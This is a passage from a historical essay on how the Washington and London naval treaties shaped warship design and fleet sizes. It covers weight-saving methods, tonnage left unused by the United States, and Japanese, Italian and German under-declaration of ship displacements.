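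The equipment that heated a boiler's water and air supply counted toward the limit, but the oil it saved did not. The high-pressure plant in the American estimate would have burned 0.6 pounds of oil per horsepower each hour instead of 0.8. On a ship carrying 3,000 tons of oil, this would save 750 tons for the same range but would not directly reduce standard displacement.

### Hiraga's Yubari and Furutaka

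A ship's hull works like a beam. When a wave lifts the middle, the ends droop, which stretches the deck and compresses the bottom. Builders usually made the hull strong enough on its own and then bolted on the armour as dead weight. Captain Yuzuru Hiraga, a Japanese naval constructor, built the armour into the hull's structure so that it helped resist the bending.

He tried the idea on a small cruiser, the Yubari, which Kikuo Fujimoto designed under his direction. According to Navypedia's *Yubari light cruiser (1923)*, the ship had an inner belt of armour 38 mm thick and nearly 60 metres long. The belt ran from the double bottom up to an armoured deck and was fastened directly to the hull's frames, without the usual plating behind it. The hull took up 31.2 per cent of the displacement, compared with 38.3 per cent on Japan's standard 5,500-ton cruisers, while the share for protection rose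 from about 4 per cent to 10. (Japanese constructors listed fittings separately, which is one reason these hull shares are lower than the British one.) On a ship of the Yubari's size, the lighter hull saved about 250 tons, almost three-quarters of the armour's weight of 343 tons.

Hiraga wanted the Yubari to match the 5,500-ton cruisers on less than 60 per cent of their displacement. It had six 5.5-inch guns, one fewer than the larger ships, and half as many torpedo tubes, but these were arranged so that it could fire as many guns and torpedoes to one side. Its smaller hull also needed only 57,900 horsepower, compared with 90,000 for the larger ships. *Light Cruiser "Yubari" (Special Destroyer Type, F.42)* (September 1922), a document in Hiraga's papers, classes the ship with destroyers, and the ship's engines were an enlarged destroyer plant.

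*Yubari* was designed to displace 3,141 tons in normal condition, but the finished ship displaced 3,560, an excess of 13 per cent. Nishida (2003), in *Yubari light cruiser*, gives 3,141 tons as the normal displacement and 2,890 as the standard. Navypedia lists 3,141 as the standard displacement and gives 3,387 for the completed ship. Its figures make the excess look like 246 tons instead of about 420, probably because they compare the design's normal displacement with the finished ship's standard displacement.

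The extra weight made the Yubari sit about 13 inches deeper. On trials it reached 34.8 knots instead of the intended 35.5, although the engines produced more than their designed power. Its range at 14 knots was 3,310 nautical miles, compared with a planned 5,000.

Nobody has established why the Yubari came out so heavy. Thick plates could explain only a little of the excess, because a hull 5 per cent over its intended weight would have added about 55 tons. A poor weight estimate is more likely, because Hiraga had no records from an earlier ship with this structure. But according to Navypedia, most later Japanese warships were overweight too, even though their designers had the Yubari's records. That suggests that designers allowed too small a margin, or that they did not control tightly enough what the navy and its yards added during construction.

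Hiraga used the same methods on the heavy cruisers Furutaka and Kako, which Japan laid down in late 1922. Their upper deck ran unbroken from bow to stern, so the hull's long structural members could be continuous, which made them lighter and stronger. Each ship had six 7.9-inch guns, a 3-inch belt and a speed of 34.5 knots on a design displacement of 7,100 tons. The Furutaka actually displaced about 7,950 tons, 12 per cent more than designed, and the Kako was more than 900 tons over.

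An extra 900 tons makes a hull of that size sit about 16 inches deeper. The added weight brought the top of the belt closer to the water, slowed the ships and forced their crews to keep the lowest portholes shut at sea. It broke no rule, because both ships were still far below 10,000 tons. The same 12 per cent error on a cruiser designed to the limit would have produced an illegal ship of 11,200 tons. Lightening a hull could also weaken it, as storm damage to some Japanese ships showed in the 1930s.

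### The Deutschland

Germany built the Deutschland under the 10,000-ton limit in the Treaty of Versailles. According to the Otago Daily Times's *Poison-Gas Battleship* (1929), that limit was meant to be in normal displacement, but the designers used standard displacement, which left out about 2,500 tons of oil. Even without the oil, the finished ship weighed more than Germany declared. It was unusually powerful for its size, with six 11-inch guns and a speed of 26 knots.

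Workers welded more than 90 per cent of the hull and built the armour belt into its structure. Estimates of the weight saved vary:

- A magazine item, *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved 500 Tons for Arms*, credits welding alone with 500 tons.
- The Otago Daily Times report gives well over 600 tons for welding, special steel and alloys together.
- Commercial Motor's *Advantages of Welded Construction* claims up to 1,000 tons for the Deutschland's sister ship, the Admiral Graf Spee.

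The most believable estimate is that welding saved about 500 to 600 tons. Later accounts put the saving at 15 per cent of the hull's weight, which would mean a riveted hull of 3,300 to 4,000 tons, a reasonable figure for the bare structure. The experts cited in Commercial Motor were wrong that the shock of firing the Graf Spee's guns would break a riveted hull. Those guns together fired about 4,000 pounds of shell, while the British battleship Nelson, which had a riveted hull, could fire more than 18,000 pounds at once.

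Diesel engines were the other novelty. Eight of them, each rated at 6,750 horsepower, drove two propellers. An ordinary marine diesel weighed over 300 pounds per horsepower, and the machinery of the fastest motor liners averaged 150. The German engines weighed less than 18. They were double-acting two-strokes, which burned fuel on both sides of each piston and delivered power from each side on every turn of the shaft. Each cylinder therefore had four times as many power strokes per turn as in a single-acting four-stroke. The designers also used light alloys and ran the engines fast, with gears to turn the propellers more slowly.

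The engines weighed under 18 pounds per horsepower, or about 420 tons in total. At 150 pounds per horsepower, they would have weighed nearly 3,600 tons, more than a third of the displacement limit.

But the diesels saved little or no weight compared with steam. The U.S. Naval Institute article estimated that shafts, pipes and other machinery doubled the German figure to about 34 pounds per horsepower, the same as in American light cruisers. The high-pressure steam plant it described would have been 200 to 300 tons lighter at the Deutschland's power, though nobody had yet built one that light for a cruiser.

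The diesels provided range. They burned about 0.45 pounds of oil per horsepower each hour, compared with 0.8 in the American cruisers. With 2,710 tons of oil, the Deutschland could travel 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. At the American rate, the same voyage would have taken about 4,800 tons, which would have required a larger and heavier hull.

The largest saving came from accepting a top speed of 26 knots. The Deutschland had about half the engine power of a fast treaty cruiser, which by the American estimate freed 1,000 tons, nearly twice as much as welding saved. The article concluded that there was nothing magical about the ship and that other navies could use the same methods. By its estimate, the guns weighed at most 50 per cent more than those of an American 10,000-ton cruiser. The six 11-inch guns fired about 50 per cent more weight of shell than the Pensacola's ten 8-inch guns,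 so the extra firepower was roughly proportional to the extra weight.

According to the article, the ship would also probably cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser built in Germany, which raised the question of whether the American or British navy would rather have one Deutschland or two ordinary treaty cruisers.

### What 10,000 tons bought in 1924 and 1931

The French cruisers Duquesne and Algérie show how much designs changed while the limit stayed the same. France ordered Duquesne under its 1924 programme and laid down Algérie in 1931, and both were designed to 10,000 tons.

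| | Duquesne | Algérie |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Eight 8-inch | Eight 8-inch |
| Thickest side armour | 1.2 inches, around the magazines | 4.3 inches |
| Weight of armour | 423 tons | 2,615 tons |
| Engine power | 120,000 hp | 84,000 hp |
| Design speed | About 34 knots | 31 knots |

The Algérie had the same main guns and six times as much armour, but was 3 knots slower. By the machinery weights above, having 36,000 less horsepower would save roughly 550 to 800 tons. That leaves about 1,400 to 1,600 tons of the extra armour to explain, or 14 to 16 per cent of the ship. Since the guns and the limit were the same, most of that weight must have come from a lighter hull and lighter machinery. Navypedia also credits the hull's improved shape. The Algérie was no slower than the Suffren class, which came between the two designs, despite having less power.

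Part of the gain may only reflect how designers classified weights. Navypedia's weight for the Algérie's armour, used in the table, differs from other published totals. The ship had long internal bulkheads that protected it from torpedoes, and a designer could list those as protection or as hull. The more armour contributes to a ship's structure, the harder it is to classify.

American cruisers changed in a similar way. A Shipscribe plan of November 1923 shows a cruiser with twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and almost no armour, which was still too heavy for the treaty. The New Orleans class, begun in 1930, had nine 8-inch guns, a belt up to 5 inches thick and a speed of nearly 33 knots. According to History of War's *New Orleans Class Cruisers*, it was the first in its series with armour meant to stop 8-inch shells. But the earlier ships were about 1,000 tons under the treaty limit,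 so the navy got much of that armour by using tonnage it had previously left unused. The American ships are therefore weaker evidence than the French ones that designers were getting more fighting power from each ton.

### How much the treaty contributed

Pen & Sword Books, introducing a history of the warships built under the treaty, says the treaty prompted "many ingenious attempts" to make the most of the permitted size. The treaty did influence how navies used these techniques, but most of the techniques had other origins.

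Japan's naval staff approved the Yubari in October 1921, a month before the Washington conference opened. Hiraga was trying to get a larger cruiser's performance from a smaller ship, which any navy short of money might want. Welding had commercial uses too. *Electric Arc Welding in Shipbuilding* describes 36 welded trawlers that fished up to 2,000 miles from port. Their owners wanted lighter hulls because the catch would spoil on a slow voyage home. Light alloys came from work on car and aircraft engines. British naval engineers looked to power stations for better boilers and experience with stronger steels.

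The treaty's main effect was to make navies willing to pay more to save weight. Without a limit, a designer can often add fighting power more cheaply by making the ship bigger than by removing weight from it. Under a limit, an expensive alloy or a difficult weld may be the only way to add another inch of armour. The Deutschland is the clearest example of a navy accepting that expense, although its limit came from the Treaty of Versailles. The 1929 U.S. Naval Institute article attributed the American navy's slow adoption of welding to conservatism, since American industry already used it widely. A tonnage limit gave naval constructors a reason to overcome that caution.

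The treaty may also have created part of the problem that these techniques solved. A 1931 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argued that wartime experience had pointed toward fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, and that the Washington negotiators had unintentionally created the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Every navy then felt it needed the largest ship allowed. The article slightly overstates the treaty's role, because Britain had already begun the Hawkins class, with 7.5-inch guns and almost the same displacement. But without the limit, designers would not have had to fit 8-inch guns, high speed and useful armour into 10,000 tons.

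After the limits lapsed, the United States built the Baltimore class, with the same nine 8-inch guns as the New Orleans. Its designers kept the welding and high-pressure steam, which were evidently useful even without a treaty, but made the ships about 4,000 tons heavier.

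## Ships built under the limit and allowances left unused

A navy that means to comply with a 10,000-ton limit designs its ships to displace less than that. A naval constructor who aims for exactly 10,000 tons will go over the limit about half the time, and the yard then has to remove equipment the navy has already paid for.

How far below the limit a navy has to aim depends on how inaccurate its weight estimates tend to be. Suppose two-thirds of its ships come out within 200 tons of the estimate and the errors follow a bell curve. To cut the chance of an overweight ship to 5 per cent, the constructors have to aim about 330 tons below the limit. To cut it to 1 per cent, they have to aim about 465 tons below. If the typical error is 400 tons, these margins double to about 660 and 930 tons. Constructors had reason to fear errors of that size in a new type of ship. Hiraga's first cruisers came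 out 400 to 900 tons over their designs, and the American sketch of 1923 on Shipscribe was too heavy even with almost no armour.

### Cruisers of 9,100 tons

The table compares the limit with each ship's weight on completion. Designers planned all these ships to the full limit, so the second column also gives the design figure. The American weights come from the Navy Department's 1935 handbook, and the Kent's from Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Kent (1926); Warship; Cruiser*.

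| Ships | Limit (tons) | Completed (tons) | Unused (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson (British battleship) | 35,000 | 33,300 | 1,700 |
| Kent (British County class) | 10,000 | 9,750 | 250 |
| Pensacola class, two ships | 10,000 | 9,100 | 900 |
| Northampton class, six ships | 10,000 | 9,050 to 9,300 | 700 to 950 |
| Portland and Indianapolis | 10,000 | 9,800 and 9,950 | 200 and 50 |
| New Orleans class, first five ships | 10,000 | 9,950 to 9,975 | 25 to 50 |
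| Farragut, Dewey and Dale (American destroyers) | 1,500 | 1,345 to 1,395 | 105 to 155 |

The first eight American treaty cruisers came to 72,900 tons, 7,100 less than the treaty allowed. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, a newspaper report written after the 1930 treaty, attributes this to the designers setting too high a safety margin because they feared going over 10,000 tons. The navy had also offered bonuses to builders who saved weight, and the builders added to the designers' margin by using welding, aluminium and other light metals wherever they could. The navy had settled the thickness of the armour long before anyone could measure the weight saved.

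The navy made the same mistake on eight ships because it began the last six before anyone had weighed a finished American treaty cruiser. The yards laid down all six Northamptons between March and September 1928, but the first of the Pensacola class to enter service, the Salt Lake City, did so only in December 1929. Workers laid the Portland's keel in February 1930. Of the seven heavy cruisers that the navy began after the Northamptons and had finished by mid-1935, none came out more than 200 tons under the limit.

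### What the missing tons could have bought

A square foot of armour one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds. A cruiser might have a belt 12 feet deep and 250 feet long on each side, and an armoured deck 250 feet long and 60 feet wide. Adding 3 inches to the belt would take about 330 tons, and adding 2 inches to the deck about 545. The total of 875 tons is slightly less than the tonnage the Pensacola left unused. Parts of that ship's belt were only 2.5 inches thick. The real gain in armour would have been smaller, because heavier armour needs more steel to support it and the ship would have floated more than a foot deeper.

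Senior officers called the early ships "tinclads". The New Orleans class used the spare weight for protection, as History of War says, but its hull was also more than 4 feet narrower and sat 3 feet deeper, so only part of the improvement came from the spare weight. The newspaper report is therefore only roughly right that the first eight ships could have been as well protected as the last ten if the designers had known in advance how much the ships would weigh.

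The report called it a "moot question" whether the navy could transfer the lost tonnage to cruisers with 6-inch guns. It probably could not, because the 1930 treaty allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers. The treaty also capped American heavy cruisers at eighteen, so the navy could not use the leftover tons for another one. The eighteen ships in the 1935 handbook total 172,425 tons out of 180,000, counting the three unfinished ones at their design weight. The treaty did not cap the number of destroyers. If one came out 100 tons light, the navy could put those tons toward the next, so the fleet lost almost nothing by leaving a margin on a single destroyer.

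A navy could also use up the margin later by adding equipment to the same ship, as the British did with the County class. One of these cruisers, the Shropshire, had a platform for an aircraft catapult, but according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the navy left the catapult off until it was clear the ship would stay within 10,000 tons. The Kent and its sisters were 150 to 250 tons under the limit in the mid-1930s, when the navy decided to give them a belt 4.5 inches thick and 6 feet deep. Such a belt weighs about a ton for each foot of the ship's length, counting both sides, so 200 spare tons would allow about 200 feet of it. Navypedia dates the first of these belts, on the Cumberland, to July 1936, when the yard also cut down one deck towards the stern.

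Such additions could eventually push a ship past the limit. The encyclopedia article *County class cruiser* puts one ship at about 10,600 tons standard after later refits, and reports that the historian Lenton doubted the Admiralty ever told the government about such excesses. The 10,000-ton limit lapsed at the end of 1936, so the extra weight may not have broken a treaty.

Because the British did not count the water in its protective layers, the Nelson was 1,700 tons under the treaty limit. MaritimeQuest's *HMS Nelson* gives a higher weight, which would leave about 1,050 tons. The 1,700 tons would have been enough to add 1.8 inches of steel over the ship's whole area at the waterline. The designers had also saved weight in small ways, such as planking the decks in fir instead of teak, though the navy later fitted teak.

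### Fleets below their ceilings

The United States left far more tonnage unused by not building ships than by building them below the size limits. The treaties allowed it about 1,186,000 tons. At the end of 1933 it had 372 ships totalling 1,038,660 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966), or 88 per cent of the allowance. But 288 of them, including nearly all the destroyers and submarines, were old enough to be replaced under the treaties. The other 84 totalled 708,550 tons, or 60 per cent of the allowance.

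Britain was closer to its ceilings. The fifteen heavy cruisers it had built or was building in 1930 took up its whole allowance for that type, and its six carriers came to about 115,000 tons out of 135,000. Stimson's figure for its total cruiser tonnage in 1929, including ships not yet begun, was 402,800 tons, which was more than the 339,000 the treaty allowed. From 1927 the British ordered up to nine destroyers almost every year, while the Americans began none between 1921 and 1931.

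British governments saved money as well. Until 1932 they told the armed services to plan for ten years without a major war. MacDonald's government halved the destroyer order for 1929 and cancelled two heavy cruisers just before the London conference. Britain, too, still had many destroyers and light cruisers from the First World War.

In the United States, a change in procedure made it harder to get ships approved. Before 1921 Congress usually authorized a ship and voted the money in the same bill. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, written while Congress was considering the 1939 naval budget, explains that from then on the navy needed one law to authorize a ship and another to pay for it. It had to defend each programme twice before the Bureau of the Budget and separately before four congressional committees. While only the Washington treaty was in force, Congress authorized 23 cruisers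 but paid for 13. Twelve destroyers left over from the 1916 programme still had no funding in 1930.

Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes the attempts to catch up after the London treaty. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to bring the navy to treaty strength by 1936. It called for these ships:

| Type | Tons in the Britten bill | Treaty ceiling |
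|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 69,000 | 135,000 |
| Light cruisers | 73,500 | 143,500 |
| Destroyers | 55,500 | 150,000 |
| Submarines | 42,100 | 52,700 |

The carrier figure is all the tonnage the ceiling allowed beyond the Lexington and Saratoga, and the light cruiser figure is nearly all the tonnage allowed beyond the ten old Omaha-class ships. The whole programme would have cost more than $500 million, and Congress did not act on it. Committees then approved a smaller bill for seven ships at about $91 million, but Congress adjourned without passing it.

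President Hoover did not want the ships. He regarded the treaty as a step toward further disarmament and worried that American building would revive the tensions the treaty had reduced. After meeting him on 12 September 1931, six days before Japan attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that "no wars are in sight".

The Depression made such a programme harder to afford, but it cannot be the main cause, because the navy had already fallen behind in the prosperous 1920s. The Depression even helped in 1933, when President Roosevelt used $238 million of emergency public works money to build 32 warships, according to the encyclopedia article *The Vinson-Trammel Act*. They included two carriers, four cruisers and twenty destroyers.

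### The Vinson-Trammell Act

U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, passed in March 1934, set the size of the navy at the treaty limits. In 1930 the Senate had overwhelmingly refused Senator David Walsh's request to declare that the United States intended to build all the tonnage the treaty allowed. The act authorized a carrier of about 15,000 tons, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines. It also gave the President standing authority to replace other ships whenever the treaties allowed, without a new authorization for each group. If the United States signed a treaty with lower limits, he could suspend construction to meet them, except on ships already under way when the act passed.

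The planners evidently calculated the destroyer figure from design weights. The navy already had 32 modern destroyers built, building or on order, 24 designed at 1,500 tons and eight at 1,850, for a total of 50,800 tons. That leaves exactly 99,200 tons under the ceiling of 150,000. But the first ships came out lighter than designed. If all eight of the Farragut class were about 130 tons under, the navy had another 1,000 tons available, about two-thirds of a 1,500-ton destroyer.

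The act provided no money. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, called it "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship" and said that the result would depend on future Congresses. Those Congresses paid for most of it. Assuming that the budget for 1939 passed, the U.S. Naval Institute article expected the country to have these totals of modern ships by the middle of that year, including ships still under construction:

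| Type | Treaty ceiling (tons) | Built or funded (tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 525,000 | 210,000 | 40% |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 330,770 | 102% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 139,970 | 93% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 55,498 | 105% |
| Total | 1,186,200 | 871,238 | 73% |

Two totals exceed the ceiling because, according to the article, other signatories had used the escape clause in the 1930 treaty, which entitled the United States to extra tonnage. Andrade says that nobody used the clause, but the article was written closer to the events and gives the tonnages. Battleships account for nearly all of the shortfall. In the other types combined, the United States had finally paid for a navy of the size the treaties allowed, more than two years after the ceilings expired.

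### How much compliance cost

The complaint that the treaties penalized honest states combines several different costs. The gap at the end of 1933 between the American allowance and the modern ships in service was 477,450 tons. It divides roughly as follows:

| Reason | Tons | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cruisers completed under the limit | 7,100 | 1.5% |
| Ships the 1930 treaty did not yet allow | 116,800 | 24.5% |
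| Ships the United States could have had by then but did not | 353,550 | 74% |

The second row consists of the last three heavy cruisers, which the treaty made the United States delay, and 86,800 tons of battleships, a figure that uses the 1935 weights and leaves out the over-age Arkansas. Britain and Japan had also agreed to stop replacing battleships, so most of this tonnage was not a penalty for honesty. The third row includes ships already under construction.

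Only the first row shows weight lost by staying safely under the limit. The loss was serious for the eight ships concerned, which averaged 9 per cent below their permitted weight, but much smaller for the next seven. The British left only 2.5 per cent unused on the Kent, and the Americans 0.5 per cent or less on the first five New Orleans cruisers. Honest navies were also at a disadvantage against rivals whose ships weighed more than declared, and better estimates of their own ships' weight could not remove it.

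The third row reflects a choice, which the U.S. Naval Institute article calls a "self-imposed reduction" meant to encourage other countries to disarm by example. American admirals replied that the treaties had set a balance, and in October 1930 the General Board wrote that this balance "fails unless each navy is actually composed of the specified tonnages". Their argument has some military force, since other powers were building closer to their limits. But the treaties set only maximums and did not stop Congress from paying for the ships. Andrade concludes that naval planners adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. He also doubts that the United States would have completed its 1916 building programme even without the treaties.

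## How Japan, Italy and Germany declared less than their ships weighed

When Japan completed the cruiser Nachi in November 1928, it declared a standard displacement of 10,000 tons, the treaty limit, but the ship was more than 1,200 tons heavier. No treaty allowed another government to go aboard and check. The first American treaty cruiser, which entered service a year later, was 900 tons under the limit.

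### What each government had to report

The duty to report new ships grew with each treaty. The table summarizes the 1922 rules from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the 1930 rules from NavWeaps and the 1936 rules from NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. All three treaties required the standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught.

| Treaty | Ships covered | When the builder had to report | Other particulars |
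|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships and carriers | On laying the keel and on completion | None |
| 1930 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well | Within a month of each event | Calibre of the largest gun |
| 1936 | All these types | At least four months before laying the keel, and within a month of completion | Engine power, speed, guns, torpedo tubes, aircraft |

The 1936 treaty also required a report each January on any important changes to ships under construction.

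Some of the best-known false figures were never treaty declarations. The 1922 reporting rule did not cover cruisers, and Japan finished all four Myoko-class cruisers, including the Nachi, before the 1930 treaty came into force. The 1930 reporting rule would have applied to Italy only once it ratified the treaty, and Italy was not among the governments that ratified it in October 1930. But the 10,000-ton limit applied to both countries from the start, so a heavier cruiser broke the 1922 treaty whether or not anyone had to report it.

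### Why the draught had to be false too

A ship's length, beam and draught fix its displacement within fairly narrow limits. Multiplied together, they give the volume of a box that would just hold the underwater part of the hull. The hull of a fast warship fills roughly half of that box, a fraction called the block coefficient. A long ton of sea water takes up almost exactly a cubic metre, so with measurements in metres:

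displacement in tons ≈ length × beam × draught × block coefficient

Germany understated the draught of the battleship Scharnhorst as well as its tonnage, which made the false tonnage more plausible. On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that the ship displaced 26,000 tons and had a length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a draught of 7.5 metres, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025). Those figures imply a block coefficient of 0.51. A German navy file of February 1938, translated in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, lists the actual displacement as 31,300 tons and the actual draught as 8.55 metres, which imply a coefficient of 0.54. If Wassner had given the true draught with the false tonnage, the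 coefficient would have been 0.45, which is too low for a heavily armoured ship.

A false draught is harder to detect than a false length or beam, because draught changes with every load of fuel, while a photograph can reveal the other two. Germany could instead have declared the true draught and a false beam of about 25 metres rather than 30. A comment on Naval Gazing estimates that a false draught could hide an excess of about 30 per cent.

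The same German file shows how the navy matched the two numbers for its next battleships, the H class. It calculated their real displacement as 56,200 tons on a draught of 9.60 metres and set out three possible declarations:

| Tonnage to declare | Draught to declare (metres) |
|---|---|
| 46,850 | 8.40 |
| 45,000 | 8.15 |
| 43,000 | 7.85 |

In each case the navy took off about a centimetre of draught for every 75 to 78 tons it meant to hide.

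Japan's declared draughts also had to match its declared tonnages. *Nachi Class*, a recognition sheet from the American Division of Naval Intelligence, lists 10,000 tons and a mean draught of 16 feet 6 inches. An American cruiser of similar size sank an inch deeper for each 63 tons of load. At that rate, the Nachi's real weight would have made it sit about 20 to 26 inches deeper than the listed draught.

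### The declared and actual figures

The weights of the Scharnhorst and Bismarck classes come from the German navy's file, and the Deutschland figure is an average based on testimony at the Nuremberg trials. Most of the other figures are rounded from later reference works, which can differ by several hundred tons for the same ship.

| Class | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
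| Myoko (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,250 to 11,630 | 12 to 16% |
| Takao (Japan) | 10,000 | About 11,350 | 14% |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% |
| Trento (Italy) | 10,000 | About 10,340 | 3% |
| Zara (Italy) | 10,000 | About 11,500 | 15% |
| Littorio (Italy) | 35,000 | About 41,350 | 18% |
| Deutschland (Germany) | 10,000 | 11,300 | 13% |
| Admiral Hipper (Germany) | 10,000 | About 14,000 | 40% |
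| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The rules also changed while some of these ships were under construction:

| Class | Rules when designed | Rules when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Myoko, Trento, Zara | 1922 treaty | 1922 treaty |
| Takao | 1922 treaty | 1922 and 1930 treaties |
| Mogami | 1922 and 1930 treaties | The same for two ships; none for two finished in 1937 |
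| Littorio | 1922 treaty | 35,000-ton limit no longer in force |
| Deutschland | Versailles | Versailles; 1935 agreement with Britain for the third ship |
| Admiral Hipper | Versailles, then 1935 agreement | None; Germany had just renounced its agreements with Britain |
| Scharnhorst | Versailles | 1935 and 1937 agreements with Britain |
| Bismarck | 1935 agreement | None |

The Trento is a much weaker example of false declaration than the others. Its excess is only about 340 tons, and two navies could differ by about 300 tons over the same cruiser by making different but honest allowances for ammunition, food and stores. The ship may have been slightly overweight, but the figure alone is not evidence of a lie.

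Naval Gazing calls the Mogami class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit. The Admiral Hipper class exceeded it by more, both in tons and as a percentage, but Germany never signed the Washington treaty.

### Japan: bad estimates, then a planned understatement

Japanese constructors designed the Myōkō class to fit the limit, or very nearly. They worked in "two-thirds trial displacement", which included two-thirds of the fuel and other consumables. The encyclopedia article *Myōkō-class cruiser* gives the design figure as 11,850 metric tons.

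According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the navy replaced the twin torpedo tubes with triple ones during construction, and in 1928 it added a deckhouse for more living space. The Naval General Staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons. The design had no margin left, so the staff knew the additions would break the treaty.

On trials the Nachi displaced 13,338 metric tons, 1,488 more than in the original design. The staff had approved 500 of those extra tons. The other 988, two-thirds of the excess, were weight that the designers had failed to predict or the yard had failed to control.

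Weapons and Warfare puts the resulting standard displacement at about 11,250 tons, apparently by raising 10,000 by about the same percentage as the trial figure. That is probably too low, because the extra weight was in the ship, not its fuel. All 1,488 metric tons should therefore be added to the 10,000, which gives about 11,460 long tons. The encyclopedia article gives 11,633.

Japan had begun three of the four Takao-class cruisers before it finished the Nachi, so their designers could not learn from its excess weight. The American navy similarly began six more underweight cruisers before it had weighed the first. As completed, the Takaos were probably about 1,350 tons overweight. Weapons and Warfare gives a much higher figure of 13,350 tons, but this describes ships of the class after refits in 1943 and 1944, so it does not show what Japan should have declared in 1932.

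Once the Japanese navy had weighed its cruisers, it knew they were too heavy but went on calling them 10,000-ton ships, so the understatement was no longer a mistake. The false weights were then used in the 1930 treaty. Its ceiling of 108,400 tons for Japanese heavy cruisers is exactly the total for eight ships at 10,000 tons and four at 7,100. The four smaller ships were the Furutaka, the Kako and two near-sisters. The Furutaka and Kako had also come out at least 850 tons heavier than designed. If the other two were similar, Japan's twelve heavy cruisers weighed about 123,000 tons, exceeding the ceiling by more than the weight of a Takao-class cruiser.

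By the time Japan began the Mogami in October 1931, its constructors had good reason to expect excess weight. They nevertheless designed the class at about 9,500 tons, while the government announced 8,500. The completed ships weighed about 11,000 tons, so about 1,000 tons of the discrepancy was already in the design before the keel was laid, and the other 1,500 were overrun. Repairs after storm damage in 1935 made the ships heavier still.

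Japan chose the 8,500-ton figure because of the limit on its total light cruiser tonnage. At that weight, four ships used 34,000 tons of the allowance, which would have covered only three ships at 11,000 tons each. The Myoko understatement had concealed oversized ships, but the Mogami figure also let Japan build more of them. It was a more deliberate deception, even though most of the extra weight was again unplanned.

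### Italy: a requirement that did not fit

The Italian navy wanted the Zara class to have eight 8-inch guns, a speed of 32 knots and an armour belt about 8 inches thick. Its constructors found that this would take far more than 10,000 tons. They reduced the belt to 5.9 inches, but the design was still too heavy, and the navy built it anyway. The excess came mainly from this choice at the design stage, when the staff could still have asked for thinner armour or smaller engines.

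It is harder to establish who gave the final approval. The naval staff set the requirement, and the constructors knew what the ships would weigh. Benito Mussolini was politically responsible as navy minister until 1929, and then Admiral Giuseppe Sirianni, who succeeded him as minister while the Zaras were under construction. It is unclear whether either man saw the true figures. A signed ministry paper comparing the estimated weight with the treaty limit would settle the matter.

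Italy did the same on a larger scale with the Littorio class. It laid down the first two ships in October 1934, when the Washington limit of 35,000 tons still applied and Mussolini was again navy minister. General Umberto Pugliese's design combined nine 15-inch guns, a speed of 30 knots and elaborate torpedo protection, and it exceeded the limit by more than 6,000 tons.

Italy had a further reason to declare 35,000 tons per ship. Before 1937 it could lay down only 70,000 tons of new capital ships, an allowance left unused from 1927 and 1929. Two Littorios at their declared weight used exactly that amount. Together they actually weighed about 82,700 tons, so declaring their real weight would have revealed that Italy had exceeded both the limit for each ship and its total allowance.

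Italy's main rival, France, had the same capital-ship allowance under the Washington treaty. Italy could not claim more tonnage without renegotiating that parity, so it had a motive to make each ship more capable.

### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

Germany began under-declaring outside the naval treaties, with the three ships of the Deutschland class. Each exceeded the Versailles limit of 10,000 tons per ship, even when measured without fuel. At Nuremberg in 1946, the defence of Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy until 1943, first gave the three ships' total as 30,000 tons, then corrected it to about 34,000 after Raeder noticed the mistake.

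The sister ships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau started as two more ships of this kind, known as D and E. In testimony excerpted in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), Raeder described how they grew. In 1934 he asked Hitler for better armour and a third turret of 11-inch guns. Hitler approved only the armour at first, which meant ships of 18,000 to 19,000 tons. Both men knew that a third turret would bring the ships to about 26,000 tons.

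That June, Raeder and Hitler discussed keeping the true displacement secret, according to Raeder's handwritten note of the conversation. Raeder told the court that navies always announced new types as late as possible, and that Hitler did not want to draw attention to the ships or endanger his coming negotiations with Britain. Raeder accepted that any foreign expert would know on seeing a ship that it was not 10,000 tons. Secrecy could therefore only delay discovery, but Germany needed only a short delay because Hitler expected to replace the Versailles limits by agreement.

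### The 1935 agreement

He got that agreement on 18 June 1935. NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) gives the terms. In principle, the limit of 35 per cent of British Commonwealth tonnage applied to each category of ship as well as to the whole fleet. The submarine limit was 45 per cent, and Germany reserved the right to claim equality after discussing it with Britain. The total still could not exceed 35 per cent, so Germany had to give up tonnage in another category to build the extra submarines.

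A week later the Admiralty worked out the allowances from the British tonnage permitted at the end of 1936. These figures are from Hansard (1935):

| Type | Share of British tonnage | German allowance (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35% | 166,163 |
| Cruisers | 35% | 118,650 |
| Destroyers | 35% | 52,500 |
| Submarines | 45% | 23,715 |
| Whole fleet, including carriers | 35% | 403,008 |

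The Admiralty counted the Deutschlands as capital ships because their guns were larger than 8 inches.

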